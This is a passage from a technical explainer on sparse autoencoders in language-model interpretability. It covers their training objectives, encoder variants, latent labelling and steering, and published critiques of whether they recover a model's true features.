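| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also looks less striking when all the active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they removed none from another expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together would reduce this to 12% for the same loss.

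The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so it can seem specialised because its inputs are already sorted. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

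These results show that explaining one token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every neuron had a perfect label. They do not show that the neurons are unreadable. This fits the objections in MIT Technology Review's report. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata acknowledged that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

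The choice of text is another concern. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A mode as rare as the tornado one has little effect on average loss, but it could matter a great deal on the one prompt where it occurs.

The first premise now looks much too strong. Many neurons in current language models have a describable role, at least when they fire strongly. This doesn't affect the fourth premise, because sparse autoencoders could recover real features even if neurons were interpretable too. But the autoencoders would then need to offer something that neurons don't, and sparsity alone may not be enough. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units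 as sparse autoencoder latents.

### Features that are curves

A separate objection, to the third premise, is that some quantities may not correspond to single directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an October 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters already in the line, compare the count with the width, and judge whether the next word fits. The study found that the character count lies along a curve that winds through several dimensions of the residual stream.

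A simplified two-dimensional example shows how an attention head can use a curve to compare two numbers. Suppose the model represents both the character count and the line width as points on a unit circle, at 2 degrees per character. A count of 55 is then at 110 degrees and a width of 60 is at 120 degrees. An attention head whose QK circuit rotates the count by 10 degrees aligns the two points, so their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. At a count of 30, the rotated point is at 70 degrees and the dot product is only 0.64. The head therefore responds most strongly when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several heads make such comparisons with different offsets, which together give a more precise estimate of the characters remaining.

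Doubling the length of a vector on this circle does not double the count it represents, so the count is not the strength of any one direction. A sparse dictionary can still describe the curve by dividing it into pieces, for example with one latent active at around 40 characters and another at around 50. Each latent is easy to label, and the researchers found units like these. But a list of them leaves out the order of the pieces and the rotation that compares them, which the model uses to do the calculation.

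The linear hypothesis still holds in a weaker form, in which a feature may occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction. Examining neurons one at a time doesn't avoid the problem either. If each neuron covers one stretch of the curve, an auditor could correctly record that each has a single function and still miss that the model is counting.

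## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early applications to language models, points out that this is the same problem as sparse dictionary learning, which researchers had studied since the 1990s. The autoencoder has to learn the dictionary from the activations alone.

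### Encoding and decoding

Researchers first choose a site in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the vector at that site for each token. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took the vectors for 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them, so that every training batch mixed many subjects.

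For a vector x with n numbers, the SAE computes M latents, where M is much larger than n, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, where each row of W_enc is used to compute one latent's activation. The second line is the decoder, where each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The SAE adds up these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation. The bias b_dec is a typical activation vector, which the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding.

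The vector (2, 1) from the earlier example combined "is about Paris" at strength 2 with "is in French" at strength 1. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each of these features, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and a third latent with direction (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and all biases are zero. The dot products of the vector with the three directions are 2, 1 and −2, so after ReLU f = (2, 1, 0). The decoder multiplies each direction by its value in f and adds the results, which gives back (2, 1).

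In a trained SAE, a latent's encoder and decoder directions usually differ. Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two directions (1 would mean the same direction). The decoder direction should match the feature as closely as possible, while the encoder direction also has to avoid picking up similar features.

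Older dictionary-learning algorithms search for the best combination of entries separately for each vector. Bricken and colleagues instead used a single pass through an encoder, partly because it needs little enough compute to run on billions of vectors. They also worried that a thorough search might recover features that the model cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to separate overlapping features should be similar to the model's.

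### The two parts of the loss

Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

averaged over the recorded vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations of all the latents, and λ sets how much it counts. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow.

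The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways. In the example, activations of 2.6, 1.8 and 1 also produce exactly (2, 1), but they add up to 5.4 instead of 3. Without a penalty, training would not favor the description with two active latents.

Training can also lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser. If the encoder halves its outputs to (1, 0.5, 0) and the decoder directions double in length, the reconstruction is still (2, 1) and the same two latents are active, but the penalty is half as large. Training could repeat this until the penalty was almost zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore keep every decoder direction at length 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction before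 adding it to the penalty, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

Even a perfectly trained SAE can only find distinctions that appear in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every text about Paris were in French, and every French text were about Paris, a single latent could represent both.

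### Measuring the result

Researchers usually report three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average vector. If the SAE's error is 0.2 and the error from guessing is 1, the SAE explains 80% of the variance. The third number is the change in the model's loss when researchers replace x with the reconstruction x̂ during a run and let the later layers use it. This test matters because a small error can fall in a direction that later layers depend on.

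Some papers convert the change in loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 3, the loss with the SAE is 3.1 and the loss with zeros in place of x is 8, the SAE recovers (8 − 3.1)/(8 − 3) = 98% of the loss. Even a poor reconstruction looks good by this measure, because zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the earlier layers computed. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

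An SAE can score better on reconstruction and sparsity without being a more useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with a separate latent for practically every possible vector. It could reconstruct any of them with one active latent per token, but it would explain nothing.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes latents sparse, but it also makes their activations too small. Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and let x be the true strength of its feature. The loss is

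(x − f)² + λf

The loss for a single latent with true strength x and activation f is (x − f)² + λf. Its slope with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at f = x − λ/2. With x = 2 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 1.8 instead of 2. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.04, but the penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.72, so the total drops from 0.8 to 0.76. Every active latent shrinks by the same 0.2, which is a larger fraction of a weak activation. A strength of 0.5 falls to 0.3, and any strength up to 0.2 becomes 0.

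Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that scaling the activations back up afterwards is not enough, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns. They trace the problem to the encoder's two jobs, which are deciding whether a latent is active and estimating how strongly. The penalty is useful for the decision but only adds bias to the estimate.

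An ordinary ReLU encoder can't easily separate these jobs. Suppose a latent reads 2 when its feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.3 removes the false alarm but also reduces the correct reading to 1.7. Newer designs drop the weak readings and leave the strong ones alone. The table shows what three of them do to the readings of four latents on two tokens:

| Encoder | Token A | Token B |
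|---|---|---|
| Readings before any cut-off | 2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 |
| ReLU | 2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 0.5 | 2, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |

A gated SAE computes a gate and a magnitude for each latent and applies the L1 penalty only to the gate. It needed about half as many active latents as a standard SAE for a similar reconstruction, but each training step took 50% more computation.

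*Jumping Ahead* introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which sets each latent to zero when its value is below that latent's learned threshold and directly penalises the number of active latents. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a given vector, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Training instead estimates the effect on the average loss from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. One drawback is that researchers need several trial runs to reach a desired L0. Another is that a few latents fire on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret, though these made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000.

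A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose L0 in advance and need no sparsity penalty. However, every token gets the same number of active latents, even if its vector contains little information.

BatchTopK relaxes TopK's limit of k latents per token by keeping the largest readings across a whole batch, with an average of k per token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. After training, the autoencoder has to switch to a fixed threshold, because otherwise the latents active on a token would depend on which other texts were in its batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both models they tested. Compared with JumpReLU in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion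 parameters, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level but did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest level.

### Dead latents

A latent whose reading is negative on every vector always outputs zero. It doesn't affect the loss and receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. These dead latents waste computation and leave the dictionary with fewer working entries than its size suggests. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

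Bricken and colleagues used resampling at four points early in training. Each time, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed each one at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They gave the new encoder weights a fifth of the usual length so that the revived latents would fire weakly at first and disturb the others as little as possible, but the loss still jumped after each resampling.

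Gao and colleagues avoided these interruptions. They initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction. They also added a small second loss term that trains the strongest dead latents to reconstruct the live latents' remaining error, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. In the SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead at the end of training, though that is still more than a million.

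### Nested dictionaries

A bigger dictionary captures more, but its latents for general concepts can stop firing on specific cases that have their own latents. Suppose commas have the vector (1, 1) and other punctuation marks have (1, 0). An SAE could describe a comma with a "punctuation" latent along (1, 0) and a "comma" latent along (0, 1), each at strength 1. It is sparser to point the comma latent along (1, 1) and leave the punctuation latent off, because this uses one active latent instead of two. The punctuation latent then means "punctuation except commas", an error called absorption.

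Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by training several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. With sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M, the loss adds up one reconstruction error for each size:

L = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all M latents)‖²

The early latents have to rebuild the vector without the later ones. If the smallest dictionary contains only the punctuation latent, and that latent stays off on a comma, the dictionary's error is 1² + 1² = 2. If the latent fires, only the second coordinate is missing and the error is 1. Training therefore favors keeping it on, and a later latent can add what is specific to commas.

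In Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than standard ones and did better on tests such as removing one concept without affecting others, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs will learn the same latents.

### Towards Monosemanticity

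*Towards Monosemanticity* was the first study to apply the whole procedure to one model in detail. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons. They had already explained one-layer models without an MLP, so this was about the simplest language model they did not understand. They recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on them, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

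To compare latents with neurons, one of the researchers scored both without knowing which was which. The scale went up to 14 and covered how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. He scored strong and weak activations separately, because a neuron that responds to several things can look consistent in its strongest examples alone. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

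This is a large difference, but it comes from one rater on the research team, who scored 162 units. The comparison also left out 460 latents that never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. The neurons came from a very small model. Cammarata's audit found one main function for most neurons in a model with 32 billion parameters, so the gap may be much narrower there.

The detailed case studies are more convincing than the ratings. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When its activation is above 5, the share is 98%. No neuron responds to Arabic script as specifically; the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. SAE training did not use the model's outputs, so this is independent evidence that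 the model uses the latent.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. An SAE on that model had its own Arabic latent, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. The rest was expensive to capture. The researchers estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and could cost more to train than the model itself.

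### What researchers train now

Few groups can afford to train SAEs at scale, so many researchers use ones that a large laboratory has released. The main open collection is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 models at all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for three sites in every layer: the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP layer. At each site, the SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers in each model have more options, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents.

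Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, including those of the transcoders. Activations take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, a vector of 5,000 numbers takes up 10 kilobytes, so storing one such vector for each of a billion tokens takes 10 terabytes for one site in one layer.

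McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs with JumpReLU and the Matryoshka method, and gave every decoder direction length 1. Because L0 is hard to choose with JumpReLU, they replaced the usual penalty with one that grows with the square of the distance from a target L0. A second penalty, on latents that fire often, could eliminate all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, they further trained the base models' SAEs on the chat models' own replies. They also fine-tuned a few SAEs to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as its activations, so that the latents would better reflect what matters for predictions.

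McDougall and colleagues write that researchers still don't agree on how to measure the quality of an SAE, and that they are now less excited about new architectures than about using SAEs to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour. Others still work on variants. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, combines BatchTopK with latents that each have their own timescale, because some features concern one word and others a whole passage.

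A turn-averaged SAE is trained on the residual stream averaged over each whole reply. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented the method as preliminary work in the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations in an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 50, and many of them concern grammar or single words. Averaging reduces this to about 50 active latents per reply.

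Turn averaging was tested on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model said 95 (the answer is 88). The strongest latents of the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged latents the better description of a message 77% of the time. But when picking the right message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. Averaging is therefore better suited to finding general behaviour than to finding exactly where something happened.

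### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. To label one, researchers usually start with the passages that activate it most. They then look at weaker activations, where an interpretation is more likely to fail. For the Arabic latent, only 25% of the tokens in its weakest activation range were in Arabic script.

A second clue is the latent's effect on the output. Researchers can multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding, as in direct logit attribution, to see which tokens it makes more likely. This captures nearly the whole effect in a one-layer model, but in deeper models it misses indirect effects that pass through later layers, so it works best for latents near the end of the model.

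Nobody can label a million latents by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude up to 49 passages for each latent, including strong and weak activations, random text, and passages in which the tokens that activated the latent most strongly appeared in other contexts. Claude wrote a short description. In a new session, it received only the description and predicted the latent's activation on each token of about 60 other passages. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations, and latents scored clearly higher than neurons. Gemma Scope 2 uses a simpler test, in which a model reads the description and sorts passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't.

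These scores can be too high when a label is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in some texts and 20 of these follow "don't" or "can't". The label "the word stop" covers all 20 activations but is wrong about the other 80 occurrences. Random passages rarely reveal this kind of error, as with the "Colorado" neuron. Bricken and colleagues made their test harder by including passages where the tokens that most activate the latent appear in other contexts.

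A high score also doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Its latents had a higher median score than those of the real model, because many of them fired on a single token, which is easy to describe and predict. The real model's latents did better when Claude had to judge from the description which tokens a latent would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for the real model's latents, 58% for its neurons, and about 50% for the shuffled model's latents, no better than guessing.

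### Working with a trained SAE in ARENA

ARENA's notebook "Interpretability with SAEs" covers how to use individual latents, while the connections between them are covered in the notebook on circuits. Learners load a pretrained SAE with the open-source library SAELens by naming a release and a site in the model, and the library downloads the weights. SAELens also works with Gemma Scope 2, as Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows. Learners can then list the latents active on a prompt, collect the examples that activate one of them most strongly, check its effect on the logits and have a language model propose a label. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows much of the same information without any code.

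The next step is to intervene. One way to ablate a latent is to set it to zero and splice in the new reconstruction, but this also adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the run, and the learner can't tell which of the two changed the output. Bricken and colleagues instead subtract only the latent's own contribution from the original vector:

x − f_i · d_i

where d_i is the latent's decoder direction. In the example with x = (2, 1), removing the Paris latent leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is exactly the French direction at strength 1. Anything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

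Steering works the same way, but sets the latent to a larger value instead of zero. When Bricken and colleagues held the Arabic latent at its maximum, their model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" in Arabic script.

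## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own features

The Arabic latent was easy to describe, and turning it up changed what the model wrote. It is a further question whether the model itself works with a unit for Arabic script, or whether the latent detects Arabic better than a simpler tool would. People who say that SAEs succeed can mean four different things:

1. Latents are readable: people can describe what activates them.
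2. Latents are causal: changing one changes the output in the way its description suggests.
3. Latents are the model's own units: the dictionary lists the parts that the model computes with.
4. Latents are useful: people can detect or control something with them better than with simpler methods.

Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, but an SAE has a single latent for "red triangle". The latent is easy to interpret, and removing it would change what the model writes about red triangles, even though the model has no single feature for them. A classifier trained on labelled examples might also detect red triangles better than the latent does.

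### The Golden Gate Bridge and other latents in Claude

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that SAEs work on a large commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

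One latent in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones are on mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responds to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Greek and Russian, and to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text.

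When Templeton and colleagues held this latent at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is the best-known SAE result, but the value was far outside the latent's normal range. Two results on computer code also used exaggerated values, but they are more informative because one step of the computation changed and the rest still made sense. One latent responds to many kinds of programming error, such as division by zero or a variable misspelt "rihgt", but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Setting it to three times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and setting it to minus five times its maximum made Claude give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Another latent responds to functions that add numbers. When the researchers turned it up and asked for the result of a function that multiplies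 1 by 2, Claude answered 3.

Ablation avoids exaggerated values. On the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', the researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's prediction shifted from "sad" towards "happy". The two latents with the largest effects represented sadness and a wish to be alone. Some of the most active latents had smaller effects, including one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases like "want to be".

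### Readable latents in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether latents are readable only if the model has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the latent.

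For Pythia-6.9B, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained model. Latents could fail the test, though, since scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

The likely reason is that latents that fire on a single token are easy to describe, which also explains the high scores of Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. Heap and colleagues measured the variety of tokens that activated each latent. In the trained model this variety increased in later layers, but in the random copies most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens. The code-error latent responds to errors that have no word in common, so it is better evidence of learned processing than a high average score.

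### Similar descriptions, different effects

Two latents can have nearly the same description but affect the output differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, studied latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates a model's MLP layers. On a prompt asking for the colour of grass, two latents fired on the word "green" and directly promoted tokens for it. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

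The researchers then looked at which later latents each one connects to. The latent that had shown no effect fed into latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes web pages use for colours. On a prompt asking for the hex value of green, suppressing this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To test this more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the output on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to change the output. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and guessing would give 0.5.

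| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the right latent would rank 2.8 on average with only the activating texts and 2.4 with all the information, compared with 3 for random guessing. The researchers chose the groups because their members looked alike, so ordinary labels probably predict effects better than these results suggest.

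### Why an SAE can merge features

The training objective can favour latents that don't match the model's features. Suppose a model uses two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are present at strength 1, so the vector is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent per feature has two activations of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along the diagonal, with direction (0.71, 0.71), can reconstruct the vector equally well with an activation of 1.41, which makes the penalty about 30% lower. For three features at right angles, each at strength 1, merging them into one latent lowers the penalty from 3 to 1.73.

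Merging helps only when the features occur together. If a text contains just the first feature, the diagonal latent can't rebuild (1, 0) accurately, so the SAE still needs separate latents for such texts. A larger dictionary has room for both the separate latents and extra ones for common combinations. Limiting the number of active latents, as TopK does, also favors merging, because a merged latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

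In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that combine several concepts by training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. The second SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Larger dictionaries also tend to replace a general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The model may well represent parts of San Francisco separately, so splitting is not necessarily a mistake. But if the number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary, researchers need another reason to say that a particular size finds the model's own features. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size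 that suits the task.

### Absorption and nested dictionaries

The incentive to use fewer active latents also causes absorption, the error that turned "punctuation" into "punctuation except commas". The label "punctuation" would still look right in every text that activates the latent, so people would find the exception only by checking where the latent stays off. This is a serious problem for monitoring, where a missed case can matter more than a false alarm.

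Matryoshka SAEs address this criticism well, but nesting doesn't seem to improve latents much in other ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka, on how well their latents classify text. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Different seeds, different latents

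If an SAE found the model's own units, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

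By this measure, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Every training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

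SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and longer training increased agreement. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because longer training makes absorption worse.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Their test is more lenient because it compares only decoder directions and lets several latents share one match.

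Removing the stable latents also did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to account for unstable latents firing less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

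As a group, the unstable latents were more reproducible than they were individually, because they occupied similar subspaces in different runs. A small example shows how this can happen. One run might have latents along the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another along

(0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67)

No latent in one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none of them match. Yet both sets of latents span the same three-dimensional space, which the two runs divide differently.

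Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. Pooling latents makes a dictionary more reproducible, but a recurring latent could still combine separate features, because every run uses a training objective that favors merging features that often occur together.

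### Tests with known answers and random parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some much more often than others. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

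This test is harder than it may look because, in 100 dimensions, 20 other features at strength 1 typically shift a reading by about 0.45, compared with about 0.16 in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The features were also independent, so a Matryoshka SAE had no general and specific features to arrange in levels. The task was still possible in principle, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In that same setting, BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, with an explained variance similar to that of the other failing designs.

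SAEs trained on Claude also favour common features. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They estimate that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

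Korznikov and colleagues next trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. They scored these SAEs with tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks published in 2025. In the probing test, a classifier uses only the latent that best separates two groups of texts, and guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact in the model's output about a subject without changing others, such as getting it to place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The reconstruction results are for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other two rows are for BatchTopK SAEs.

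| Test | Fully trained | Decoder directions kept near random start | Decoder directions fixed at random | Encoder directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starts did about as well as trained ones, and their latents were nearly as readable (0.88 compared with 0.90). But each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start, so a latent that began at right angles to a feature could still turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Fixing the directions completely harmed reconstruction and editing much more, which suggests that training does find better directions, but it made no difference to probing. With more than 70,000 latents, one will often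 correlate with a concept by chance, so probing scores are weak evidence of whether a dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a reproducible dictionary would be incomplete if it left out something the model uses. The lowest explained variance for the Claude SAEs was 65%. At that level, the error vector is about 0.59 times (the square root of 0.35) as long as the activation's typical distance from the average. The GPT-4 SAE damaged the model's predictions, which shows that such errors can matter.

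Successful steering doesn't show that this missing part is unimportant, because Templeton and colleagues kept the original error in place when they changed a latent. The later layers received the Golden Gate change along with everything the SAE did not reconstruct. Larger SAEs reduce the error, but the researchers thought that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model.

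### Detecting a known concept

The early results came mostly from selected examples. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of the Claude study, objected that the study had not shown SAEs to be competitive for diagnosing or fixing problems in models. The obvious competitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation vector.

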